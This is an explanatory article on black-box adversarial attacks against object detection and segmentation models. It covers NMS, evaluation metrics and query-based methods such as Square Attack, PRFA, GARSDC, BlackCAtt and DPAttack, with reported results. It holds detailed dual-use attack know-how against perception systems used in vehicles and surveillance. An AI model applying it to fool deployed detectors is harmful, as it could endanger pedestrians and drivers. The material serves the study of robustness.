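# Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection and Segmentation Models, and the Risks for Safety-Critical Perception

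## What do detection and segmentation models compute, and what does a black-box attacker see?

An object detector finds the objects in an image and outputs a list of rectangles, each with a class such as "person" or "car" and usually a confidence score. A segmentation model assigns labels to individual pixels. Neural networks do both jobs in driver assistance, drones, robots and camera surveillance. An adversarial attack on such a network is a deliberate change to its input, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the output wrong. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the network's internals and must work from its outputs or develop the attack on other models. The difficulty depends on how the network computes its output from the pixels and how much the output reveals about that computation.

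### One street image, from pixels to boxes

Given a photograph of a street with a pedestrian, a parked car and a stop sign, a detector first runs it through a stack of layers, the backbone, which turns the pixels into grids of numerical features. A prediction head then predicts boxes from every position in those grids at once, which gives far more boxes than the three objects in the scene. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is the most widely deployed family of fast detectors, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a head with 8,400 candidates per image. Each candidate consists of four numbers for the box and one score per class. COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, has 80 object classes, so each candidate has 84 numbers and the full output has 84 × 8,400 = 705,600.

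The score's meaning varies slightly between detectors. The first YOLO (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015, *You Only Look Once*) multiplies the probability of a class, given that an object is present, by a box confidence that combines the probability of an object with how well the box fits it. Some other detectors have no separate "objectness" term and use only the class score.

*DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes two filters that then reduce the number of candidate boxes. The first discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold. The second, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicates. It keeps the best-scoring box of a class, discards every other box of that class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the best remaining box. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided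 by the area they cover together.

Suppose five boxes pass the confidence threshold: two on the pedestrian (0.91 and 0.88), two on the car (0.85 and 0.70) and one on the sign (0.77). The pedestrian's boxes are both 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the second is 10 pixels to the right of the first. They share 90 × 200 = 18,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 18,000 = 22,000, so their IoU is 18,000 / 22,000 ≈ 0.82. This is above the NMS threshold of 0.7, so NMS removes the lower-scoring 0.88 box. If the car's two boxes overlap as closely, NMS also removes the 0.70 box, and the final list has three entries. Someone outside the model can't see the 0.88 box, even though it was also a good detection of the pedestrian.

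The operator chooses both thresholds, and an attacker may have to guess them. They also affect speed, because NMS takes longer when more boxes reach it. When Zhao and colleagues raised YOLOv8's confidence threshold from 0.001 to 0.05, the time for the core NMS step fell from 2.36 to 1.06 milliseconds, but accuracy on COCO dropped by 1.7 points.

### Detector families, and what "real-time" means

Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is the classic two-stage detector. At each position on the feature grid, its first stage scores nine reference boxes, called anchors (three sizes in three shapes), for whether they contain an object. A 1000 × 600 image yields about 20,000 anchors. NMS reduces the resulting proposals to about 2,000, and in normal use the best 300 go to the second stage, which classifies each one and adjusts its edges.

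One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes in a single pass. The first YOLO divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all.

Transformer detectors can suppress duplicate boxes without NMS. DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), has 100 learned slots, called object queries, each of which yields either one box with a class or "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one slot, so a duplicate counts as an error. The attention layers, in which the calculation for each slot draws on all the others, learn to inhibit repeats. When Carion and colleagues applied NMS anyway, it improved accuracy after the first decoder layer but slightly reduced it after the last ones, where it deleted correct boxes. Duplicates can still occur, and *DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues,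 2022), which presents a more accurate descendant of DETR, shows an example in which a version of the model without extra training on near-miss boxes put three boxes on one boy.

The families have since become more similar. YOLO26's default head outputs at most 300 boxes and runs without NMS, though users can still choose the 8,400-candidate head for slightly higher accuracy. One therefore cannot tell from the name YOLO alone whether a system uses NMS. Transformer detectors have meanwhile become fast, and *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux et al., 2025) reports the first real-time detector to pass 60 mAP on COCO.

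| Detector | How it removes duplicates | Reported speed (frames per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | NMS | 5 on a K40 GPU (Ren and colleagues) |
| First YOLO | Grid layout, plus optional NMS | 45 on a Titan X GPU (Redmon and colleagues) |
| DINO | Attention between queries | 5 on a T4 GPU (Zhao and colleagues) |
| RT-DETR (ResNet-50 backbone) | Attention between queries | 108 on a T4 GPU (Zhao and colleagues) |
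| YOLO26, smallest to largest | One box per object, learned in training | about 590 to 85 on a T4 GPU (Jocher and colleagues) |

"Real-time" has no single definition. Redmon and colleagues set the threshold at 30 frames per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per image. Robinson and colleagues compare real-time models that take up to 40 milliseconds, or 25 frames per second. Some applications can use lower frame rates. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, cite at least 10 frames per second for traffic monitoring and 2 to 3 for watching people walk through an area. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 1.4 metres between frames at 10 frames per second, and under half a metre at 30. Published speeds can also be misleading because timings for YOLO models often leave out NMS, as Robinson and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues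 both point out.

### Segmentation: pixels, objects and prompts

A semantic segmentation model scores every class at every pixel and labels the pixel with the highest-scoring one. For the street photograph, it outputs a map of road, building, sky and person. Two pedestrians standing shoulder to shoulder merge into one "person" region because the output doesn't distinguish individuals. The model produces no list of candidates and doesn't use NMS. An attacker faces several hundred thousand pixel labels instead of a few boxes.

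Instance segmentation gives each object its own mask and usually builds on a detector. Mask R-CNN adds a mask branch to a two-stage model. YOLO models use a method that takes less computation. They compute a small set of prototype maps once per image and a short list of weights for each detected object. The object's mask is the weighted sum of the prototypes, Mᵢ = Σₖ cᵢₖPₖ, where Pₖ is the k-th prototype and cᵢₖ is its weight for object i. Because the mask depends on the detection, an attack that removes the detection also removes the mask. Carion and colleagues extended DETR to cover countable "things" such as cars and uncountable "stuff" such as sky in one output. That version discards detections with confidence below 85%, then assigns each pixel to the highest-scoring mask.

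Promptable models let the user choose what to segment. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes points or boxes as prompts, and SAM 2 adds a memory so that it can follow an object through a video. Both return one object per prompt. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", or an example box, and returns a mask for every match. The model contains a DETR-type detector, which scores each candidate by multiplying how well it matches the prompt by a score, shared across the whole image, for whether the concept is present at all. A separate output labels each pixel as matching or not. The model processes an image with more than 100 detected objects in 30 milliseconds on an H200, a data-centre GPU.

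*The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes this as a move from a spatial problem to a semantic one, where accuracy depends on how well the model's text and image features line up. The prompt is one more unknown for an attacker, since the same altered image may be paired with a click or a phrase, though this may be a smaller obstacle than it sounds. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) points out that SAM 3's encoder processes each image once and produces the same features whatever the prompt, so damage to those features could carry over from one prompt to another.

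### What counts as an adversarial example

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make a loss L small. The loss measures the error between the model's output for an image x and the correct answer y. An attack leaves θ alone and searches for a change δ to the image that makes the loss large. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, give the standard form:

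maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An adversarial example is x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is a perturbation whose size is limited by the budget ε. A detector's loss usually has separate terms for class, box position and objectness, and an attacker can attack any of them. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker maximises the loss for the true label minus the loss for the desired one.

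The symbol ‖·‖ stands for a norm, a way to measure the size of a change. Take a strip of four grey pixels with values 120, 130, 90 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and let an attack change them to 124, 130, 87 and 200. Then δ = (4, 0, −3, 0), and the three common norms come out as follows:

- L0 counts the changed pixels: 2.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of squares: √(16 + 9) = 5.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single change: 4.

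With a budget of ε = 8 under L∞, papers often write 8/255, this change is allowed. With ε = 3 it is not.

Which of two attacks is larger can depend on the norm. On a grey image of 640 × 640 pixels, an attack that shifts every pixel by 8 has an L∞ of 8 and an L2 of 8 × 640 = 5,120, and it changes all 409,600 pixels. An attack that shifts every pixel in a 64 × 64 square by 128 changes only 1% of the image, but its L∞ is 128 and its L2 is 8,192. The first may pass for camera noise, while the second is an obvious patch. L∞ budgets suit faint changes spread over the whole image; for patches, researchers limit the area instead. Winter and colleagues found that one published attack exceeded its stated budget, producing changes of up to 7 when run with ε = 5.

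### How researchers score the damage

A reported box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the real object's box exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. If the pedestrian's 100 × 200 box shifts 20 pixels sideways and 40 down, it still covers 64% of the original area, but the IoU falls to 12,800 / 27,200 ≈ 0.47 and the detection counts as a miss.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off for one class in a single number, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes. The drop in mAP from clean to attacked images is the most common measure of an attack on a detector.

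The term "mAP" refers to two different calculations. Many attack papers compute it at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the main COCO score, often called just "AP", averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The basic DETR model scores 62.4 on the first and 42.0 on the second, so a reader comparing "mAP after attack" across papers has to check which one each paper used. Other metrics measure particular kinds of damage.

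Semantic segmentation is scored by mean IoU (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the reference map assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. mIoU is the average over classes. Suppose a scene has 9,800 road pixels and 200 person pixels, and an attack makes the model label the whole person as road. The model still labels 98% of the pixels correctly, but the IoU is 0.98 for road and 0 for person, so mIoU drops to 0.49. In a dataset with many classes, losing one class lowers the average much less.

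### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change all the pixels at once to increase the loss fastest. Black-box attackers can't compute the target's gradients, and they differ in what they have instead.

A score-based attacker submits an image and gets back a box labeled "person, 0.91". If a small change to the image lowers the score to 0.88, the change probably helped. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* that detectors reveal less than image classifiers do. A score-based attacker typically gets a score for every class from a classifier, but gets only the boxes that survived non-maximum suppression (NMS) and each box's top-class score from a detector. The paper therefore places the setting somewhere between score-based and label-only.

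A label-only attacker sees boxes, classes or masks without scores. Most small changes to the image don't visibly change this output unless they push a score across a threshold, although a box that moves by a few pixels still gives the attacker some information.

Some attackers cannot query the target at all. Someone with a printed pattern, for example, cannot see the boxes that a passing car's detector outputs. These attackers have to build the attack on a surrogate, a model they own and can compute gradients for, and hope that the attack transfers to the target.

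Many papers add a grey-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the target's architecture but not its parameters. Its boundaries are loose, and Winter and colleagues mention the same attack, which combines surrogate models with queries, under both the grey-box and black-box headings. The label matters less than the information the attack used: boxes, scores, architecture, training data, or a number of queries.

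### What can go wrong in the output

The surveys by Winter and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues sort attacks by their result. On the street image, an attack could have these effects:

- The pedestrian vanishes from the list, typically because the attack has pushed the scores of the boxes there below the confidence threshold.
- The detector reports an object where there is none. Some attacks shrink the candidate boxes so that they no longer overlap, and NMS then lets them all through.
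- The stop sign gets the wrong class, either any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one that the attacker picked (a targeted attack).
- The box around the car moves or changes size. One method raises the confidence of badly placed candidates until they displace the good ones in NMS.
- The answer comes late, because a flood of invented boxes keeps NMS busy.

Delaying the output is an attack on availability, and the rest are attacks on the output's integrity. Many attacks are not designed to cause a particular result and produce a mixture. Similar failures occur in segmentation, where pixels change class, masks disappear or spread, and a promptable model returns the wrong region or none.

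### Why a detector is harder to attack by query than a classifier

An attack on a classifier has to change one label, but Liang and colleagues count an attack on a detector as successful only if every box the detector reports either has the wrong class or overlaps the real objects by less than 0.5 IoU. COCO images contain seven objects on average, and one training image contains 63.

They identify two difficulties, one of which is the number of targets. A box needs two corner points, so an image with d pixels has on the order of d² possible boxes, against order d for classification. For a 640 × 640 image, that is tens of billions of boxes. This comparison overstates the practical problem because real detectors score only hundreds or thousands of candidates, though even 8,400 candidates is many more than one.

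The other difficulty comes from NMS. Suppose an attacker uses several hundred queries to lower the pedestrian's 0.91 box to 0.20, below the confidence threshold. That box no longer suppresses the overlapping 0.88 box, which now appears in the output ten pixels to the right, so the pedestrian is still detected. The attacker, who sees only the final output, watches the score fall from 0.91 to 0.88 and then stop responding to the changes that had worked so far. To succeed, a query attack has to lower the scores of all the overlapping candidates together, including those the attacker cannot see.

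This argument depends on NMS, which is used by all the detectors that Liang and colleagues name as targets (Faster R-CNN, YOLO, ATSS and FCOS, which predicts boxes without anchors). DETR and the default mode of YOLO26 don't use NMS, so they have no suppressed boxes left over after the network has run. They may still have spare candidates inside the network. The boy with three boxes in the DINO experiment suggests that several queries can detect the same person. If attention normally suppresses all but one of them, another may produce a detection when an attack weakens the first.

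## How can an attacker defeat a detector using only its answers?

In a query attack, the attacker submits an altered image, reads the boxes the detector returns and uses them to choose the next alteration. Some methods use the answers to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker could compute directly. Others try random changes and keep the ones that help, and a few work without confidence scores. Researchers first built most of these methods for image classifiers. On a detector, the methods also have to deal with several objects at once and with the duplicate boxes that NMS removes from the output.

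### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose the attacker has a single number that measures the attack's progress, such as a loss that rises as the detector's confidence score for a pedestrian falls. The obvious way to measure the gradient of that loss is to raise one pixel value, query the model, put the value back and move on to the next. A colour image of 640 × 480 pixels has 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 values, so one gradient would take almost a million queries.

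Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the values at once instead. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues turned this general optimization method into an attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). The attacker draws a random direction u, which has one random number for every pixel value, and queries the model twice: once with a small multiple of u added to the image and once with it subtracted. The difference between the two losses shows whether the direction helps, and by how much. After n directions, the estimate is their average, each weighted by its difference. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives the formula as

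ĝ = (1 / 2σn) Σᵢ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where σ sets the size of the test change. The attacker moves every pixel value a small step according to the sign of ĝ, clips any value that has left the budget ε, and starts again from the new image.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient, which the attacker doesn't know, is (3, −1). Along the random direction (1, 0.5), the loss rises at a rate of 3 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, which contributes 2.5 × (1, 0.5) = (2.5, 1.25) to the estimate. Along (−0.4, 1.2), it changes at a rate of −2.4, which contributes (0.96, −2.88). The average is about (1.7, −0.8), which has the same signs as the true gradient and took four queries to estimate.

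With 921,600 values, the gradient estimate is much less accurate. When the number of directions n is far smaller than the number of values d, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(n/d), where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. Fifty directions, which take 100 queries, give √(50 / 921,600) ≈ 0.007. Many steps that are only slightly aligned with the true gradient can still add up, but 4,000 queries allow only 40 of them.

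NES also relies on a loss that changes smoothly. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that NES's performance varied from one classifier to another, and suggests that less smooth networks make its gradient estimate unstable. The problem is probably worse for detectors, since NMS can replace one box with another between two paired queries.

### Random search with squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, gave up on the gradient. Their attack for L∞ budgets works as follows:

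1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and shift each colour channel of each stripe by either +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the shift of the whole square to +ε or −ε.
3. Query the model with the new image. Keep the square if the loss has improved and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the prediction changes or the queries run out.

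For a classifier, the loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the attack succeeds once this goes below zero.

With ε = 8, a pixel value of 130 becomes either 122 or 138. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose these extremes because successful L∞ perturbations usually sit at the limits of the budget, so searching intermediate values would waste queries. The squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters process small blocks of neighbouring pixels. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves the area of the square after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, so its changes go from coarse to fine.

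Each trial takes one query, while each NES direction takes two, and a single trial can change thousands of pixel values. The attack also works on models whose gradients are misleading or close to zero, a common side effect of defences that only appear to work. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that this general kind of random search converges when the loss is smooth, but one of the proof's assumptions doesn't directly hold for the square-shaped updates. The evidence for using squares is mainly experimental: on ImageNet classifiers, the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter, the best earlier method.

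SignHunter, by Abdullah Al-Dujaili and Una-May O'Reilly, also allows only changes of +ε or −ε but searches in a fixed order. It divides the image into coarse blocks, flips the sign of the change in each block, keeps the flip if the loss improves, and then repeats this with finer blocks. In effect, it estimates the gradient's sign in each region and ignores the gradient's magnitude.

### PRFA: random search adapted to boxes

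Liang and colleagues built the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA) on top of Square Attack. They believed it to be the first query attack on object detectors. It needs a loss that covers a whole list of boxes, and theirs adds up a term for each pair of a returned box b and a real object g of the same class:

- If the score of b is at least 0.9, the term is the IoU of b and g. The attacker makes progress by pushing the box off the object.
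- If the score is below 0.9, the term is λ times the score of b minus the best score of any other class, where λ is a constant that balances the two cases. The attacker makes progress by lowering the confidence.

The attacker tries to minimize the total. In the street photograph, the IoU rule initially applies to a pedestrian box with a score of 0.91. Once the attack has lowered the score to 0.88, the score rule applies instead. As printed, the formula requires slightly more access than Liang and colleagues assume, because a detector that returns only the top class doesn't reveal the score of the next-highest class.

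PRFA then changes the search in three ways. First, it places patches only where objects are likely to be. Liang and colleagues had looked at perturbations from two white-box attacks and found that the large changes clustered on the outlines and key points of objects, so they saw little point in using queries on empty areas such as sky. They tried masks and key points from other detectors as guides, but in the reported experiments PRFA uses only the boxes that the target returns.

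The attack uses flipping to counter NMS. After drawing a square with a shift of +ε or −ε, it divides the square into top and bottom or left and right halves and reverses the sign in one of them. Liang and colleagues had noticed that a detector is more likely to split an object into separate boxes when different parts of the object carry different noise. A square with opposite halves disturbs the best box and those around it, whereas a uniform square might suppress the best box but leave the one beside it intact.

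The attack also changes several patches in one query. It starts with four, drops to two after 20 queries, and changes only one at a time after 100. The parallel phase is therefore short, but it comes when the patches are largest.

Each square's side is a = √(e × w × h), where w and h are the image's width and height and e is the share of the image's area that the square covers, initially 5%. For a 640 × 480 image, the initial side is √(0.05 × 307,200) = √15,360 ≈ 124 pixels. The share halves on a schedule similar to Square Attack's, which reduces the side to about 88 pixels after 20 queries, 62 after 100, 44 after 400, 31 after 1,000 and 22 after 2,000.

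### What PRFA achieved, and what it cost

Liang and colleagues tested the attack on the first 100 images of the COCO validation set, with ε set to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 of 255 levels) and a limit of 4,000 queries per image. The attack lowered Faster R-CNN from 0.51 to 0.21 mAP (the main COCO score) after 3,331 queries on average, and YOLOv3 from 0.45 to 0.24 after 2,949. For comparison, they adapted NES, SignHunter and Square Attack to the same loss. NES used almost all of its allowed queries and lowered Faster R-CNN only to 0.49.

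The table gives these results and those of a later attack, GARSDC. The average number of queries is in brackets, and a dash means neither paper reports a result.

| Detector | Clean mAP | NES | SignHunter | Square Attack | PRFA | GARSDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.21 (3,331) | – |
| YOLOv3 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.24 (2,949) | – |
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.20 (3,500) | 0.04 (1,837) |
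| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.23 (3,395) | 0.15 (3,106) |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | – | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 (3,220) | 0.23 (2,691) |
| GFL | 0.59 | – | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.31 (3,570) | 0.16 (1,838) |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | – | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 (3,697) | 0.12 (2,817) |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | – | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.41 (3,925) | 0.28 (2,938) |

Most of PRFA's effect comes from random squares and a suitable loss. In a test on Faster R-CNN that added the components one at a time, random squares anywhere in the image lowered mAP from 0.52 to 0.28. Restricting the squares to object regions lowered it to 0.26, and adding flipping and parallel patches lowered it to 0.21. On FCOS, Square Attack did more damage than PRFA but used about 180 more queries.

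The averages are also close to the 4,000 limit, which suggests that the attack ran out of queries on many images. After the attack, Faster R-CNN still had an mAP of 0.42 at the looser IoU threshold of 0.5, down from 0.72. So the typical outcome was a badly degraded list of boxes, well short of the complete failure that Liang and colleagues aimed for. The attack is quick for anyone who can feed images to the detector freely, since 3,331 queries take under two minutes at 30 images per second.

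### GARSDC: false boxes and a head start

If a detector loses its best box for the pedestrian, it may report the next best one. Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, tried to block that replacement with false detections. Their loss divides the returned boxes into correct and false ones, and gives equal weight to pushing the correct boxes towards any other class and preserving the labels of the false ones.

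GARSDC uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidate solutions and recombines them. Here the population is just two perturbations. In each round, the attack picks a random square, splits it into four parts and compares how well the two perturbations do there. It then replaces some of the weaker one's values with the stronger one's and makes random changes to the result. The attack limits each comparison to a small region because a full image has too many values for an ordinary genetic algorithm. In tests, a genetic algorithm run over the whole image did worse than the version limited to random squares.

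The attacker prepares the two candidates with 20 steps of a white-box attack on two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and an older detector called SSD, instead of starting from noise, and hopes that some of the effect transfers to the target. The researchers surveyed more than 40 detectors and found that over 80% used a ResNet-family backbone, so a surrogate with such a backbone has a good chance of resembling the target.

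With this start, ATSS fell from 0.54 to 0.04 mAP and YOLOX from 0.52 to 0.23. The surrogates' contribution varied by detector. On GFL, which uses a ResNet-type backbone, adding the reward for false boxes to PRFA lowered mAP from 0.31 to 0.27, while keeping PRFA's original loss and giving it a surrogate-made start instead lowered mAP to 0.21. On YOLOX, which has a different type of backbone, the same start left PRFA at 0.31, and only the full method with both surrogates reached 0.23. The near-total failure of ATSS is therefore partly due to transfer from the surrogates, which makes it weaker evidence of what queries alone can do.

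According to its abstract, GARSDC cuts queries "by about 1000 times", which would mean a handful per image. The reduction given in the results section is an average of 980 queries compared with PRFA. In the table, the average over the six detectors fell from roughly 3,550 to 2,540, a little under 30%. Oddly, the SignHunter, Square Attack and PRFA figures for FCOS are identical in the two papers, although one describes a ResNet-50 backbone and the other a ResNeXt-101.

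GARSDC reduced accuracy proportionally least for large objects. On YOLOX, mAP fell from 0.76 to 0.42 for objects above 96 × 96 pixels and from 0.27 to 0.10 for those under 32 × 32. The researchers expected this because their method breaks the search into small areas. A pedestrian close to a car's camera fills a large part of the image, so an average over all sizes may overstate the danger at short range.

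### Which pixels does the detection depend on?

PRFA assumes that the pixels worth attacking lie inside the box, but Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found in *Out-of-the-box* that detections often depend on pixels outside it. For each detection, they looked for a minimal sufficient pixel set, which still produces the detection when the rest of the image is masked but no longer does if the set is made any smaller. The ReX tool finds such a set by covering parts of the image, checking whether the detection survives, and ranking the pixels by how much they matter. On COCO images, 62% of these sets extended beyond the box.

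An attacker can therefore remove some detections by changing background pixels. A single change such as blur or noise, with no further search, removed 3.3% of YOLO's detections when applied to the causal pixels outside the box and 7.8% when applied to those inside, but the successful changes inside the box covered about three times the area. In one example, a barely visible blur outside a cake's box made the detector miss the cake. The detector's original confidence was only 0.27, so a small change may have been enough.

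The full attack, BlackCAtt, uses the ranking to decide where to put noise. One version, which needs only labels and boxes, centres a soft-edged spot of noise on each of the 3 to 15 highest peaks in the ranking, tries different widths and strengths, and then shrinks whatever worked. Under a limit on visible change, measured by a neural network trained to compare images, the best variant removed the detection in 33% of attempts on YOLOv11 and created a false one in 53%. Noise placed around the edge of the box succeeded in 10% and 23% of attempts, respectively.

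When scores are available, BlackCAtt can also steer existing attacks towards the causal pixels. Navaratnarajah and colleagues compared several attacks on YOLOv11, with at most 3,500 iterations each. Some could change the whole image, up to the equivalent of shifting every value by 4 of 255 levels. Others, such as Sparse-RS, a random search over individual pixels, could change only 0.5% of the pixels but by any amount. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

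| Attack on YOLOv11 | Limit | Remove the box | Change its class | Add a false box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Faint change | 27.7% | 5.4% | 79.2% |
| PRFA | Faint change | 17.7% | 0.2% | 55.6% |
| BlackCAtt | Faint change | 22.8% | 1.4% | 68.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 0.5% of pixels | 76.9% | 5.6% | 88.2% |
| BlackCAtt | 0.5% of pixels | 58.2% | 4.6% | 65.3% |

The number of queries needed depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Square Attack needed an average of 107 queries to add a false box, 274 to remove a real one and 840 to change a class. Adding false objects is evidently the easiest of the three by query, which can't be seen in studies that report only mAP. Square Attack also beat PRFA on all three goals in this test, whereas PRFA did better on Faster R-CNN. Each image in this test contained only one detection, so PRFA's methods for handling crowded scenes helped less.

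BlackCAtt's advantage is that it changes less of the image. When guided to the causal pixels, Square Attack changed about 7% of the image instead of nearly all of it, and its success rate at removing boxes fell only from 27.7% to 24.0%. However, the attacker must first find the causal pixels, which takes about 2,125 extra queries per image, far more than the plain attack needs. The same search can be used for all three goals on that image.

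RT-DETR, the transformer detector in these tests, was the hardest to attack. The single-step changes inside the box removed 0.10% of its detections, compared with 7.8% of YOLO's, even though RT-DETR has no duplicate detections hidden by NMS for an attack to overcome. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suspect that many detections have several independent sufficient sets, so destroying one leaves the others in place. They offer this as a general explanation for why their attacks fail, and it hasn't been tested for RT-DETR specifically.

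NES is also used in attacks limited to small regions, where there are fewer values to estimate. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) applies it to patches against YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the transformer detector YOLOS. *ColorFD* (2026) uses finite differences, a closely related method, to guide a physical attack on aerial-image detectors.

### Searching with labels alone

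A small change to an image rarely changes the model's label, which is all a label-only attacker sees, so the search starts from a change that is larger than the attacker wants. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Wieland Brendel and colleagues start their Boundary Attack with a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong. The attack then moves this image closer to the original in random steps, keeping only the steps after which the model is still wrong.

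*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) turned the same idea into a quantity that an attacker can minimize. Choose a direction d, a pattern of changes to the pixels, and increase its strength r until the output becomes wrong. The smallest strength that works is

g(d) = min { r > 0 : the model is wrong on x + r·d }

Each query returns only a yes or a no, but g(d) is a number that usually changes smoothly as the pattern changes. The attacker finds g(d) by binary search, trying a lower strength after each success and a higher one after each failure.

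RayS, by Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu, simplifies the choice of pattern by allowing only +1 or −1 for each pixel value. It begins with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole image. Suppose the pedestrian's box disappears at a strength of 20 levels. RayS reverses the sign of half the values and measures again. If the box now disappears at 17, it keeps the reversal. It then reverses the other half, and if the strength needed rises to 23, it undoes that change. It continues with quarters, eighths and so on until the strength needed fits within the budget. SignHunter uses a similar procedure but measures the score instead of the strength.

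Measuring takes many queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one binary search takes about 20 queries to reach a precision of 0.001. ADBA, a 2025 method by Feiyang Wang and colleagues, avoids most of these searches by comparing two patterns at the same strength. If only one makes the model fail, ADBA keeps that one, and the comparison has taken two queries. If both do, it lowers the strength step by step until one stops working. If neither does, it keeps the old pattern.

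### DPAttack: a better first guess

Liu and colleagues argue that uniform brightening is a poor starting point for these methods because it has little to do with what confuses a network, so the search uses most of its queries to undo it. Their attack, DPAttack, instead builds a starting pattern from the image itself, without any queries. It divides the image into small blocks and breaks each block down into frequencies, much as JPEG compression does. It then measures how much each frequency varies from block to block and draws random noise with the same variation. Finally, it converts the noise back to pixels and keeps only the sign of each value.

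On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the resulting pattern needed an average strength of only 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1 to change the label, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting pattern and 0.518 for RayS's. That is already close to a budget of 0.05.

The paper attributes this to a match between the frequencies that vary most in natural images and the frequencies networks are most sensitive to. The evidence for that match is uneven. For brightness, the correlation is 0.81 on one transformer classifier but only 0.03 on ResNet-50, where the starting pattern did so well. ResNet-50's correlation exceeds 0.9 for the two colour channels, but networks are less sensitive to those.

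DPAttack's refinement step resembles ADBA's, but it flips whole runs of neighbouring values that have the same sign in the starting noise. A fixed division into halves and quarters would split these runs. For an ImageNet image of 150,528 values, flipping whole runs leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units to search, depending on the block size.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack mainly on classifiers, but also on Faster R-CNN with COCO images and on the promptable segmentation model SAM. The attack had access only to the boxes or masks these models returned. The researchers counted an attack on the detector as successful if the average precision for that image fell below 0.2, and an attack on SAM if the mask's IoU fell below 0.5.

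| Target | Attack | Success within 50 queries | Success within 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ADBA | 17.0% | 39.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | DPAttack | 43.5% | 70.5% |
| SAM | ADBA | 4.5% | 43.5% |
| SAM | DPAttack | 36.0% | 68.0% |

The DPAttack rows show its simplest variant, which was also the best of the three tested. The other two came within eight percentage points of it. With the 50-query limit, half of the successful attacks on each target took no more than six queries. That leaves almost no room for a search, so those attacks succeeded almost entirely because of the starting pattern.

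These percentages aren't comparable with PRFA's results. PRFA's mAP is a single score for all 100 images, whereas DPAttack's success rate counts the images that fall below a threshold. A detector can score below an average precision of 0.2 and still find one or two objects, and if it was already doing badly on an image, a small drop is enough to count as a success. The SAM criterion is similarly easy to meet when the mask was poor to begin with. But ADBA succeeded much less often under the same criteria, so DPAttack does improve on earlier label-only methods.

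DPAttack's advantage over ADBA depends on the target model. On a standard ResNet-50 with 50 queries, DPAttack changed the label of 55% of images, while ADBA changed 22.5%. On an ImageNet classifier trained to resist attacks, with 1,000 queries, DPAttack's best variant reached 50.5%, compared with 45% for ADBA.

### What the attacker loses when scores are hidden

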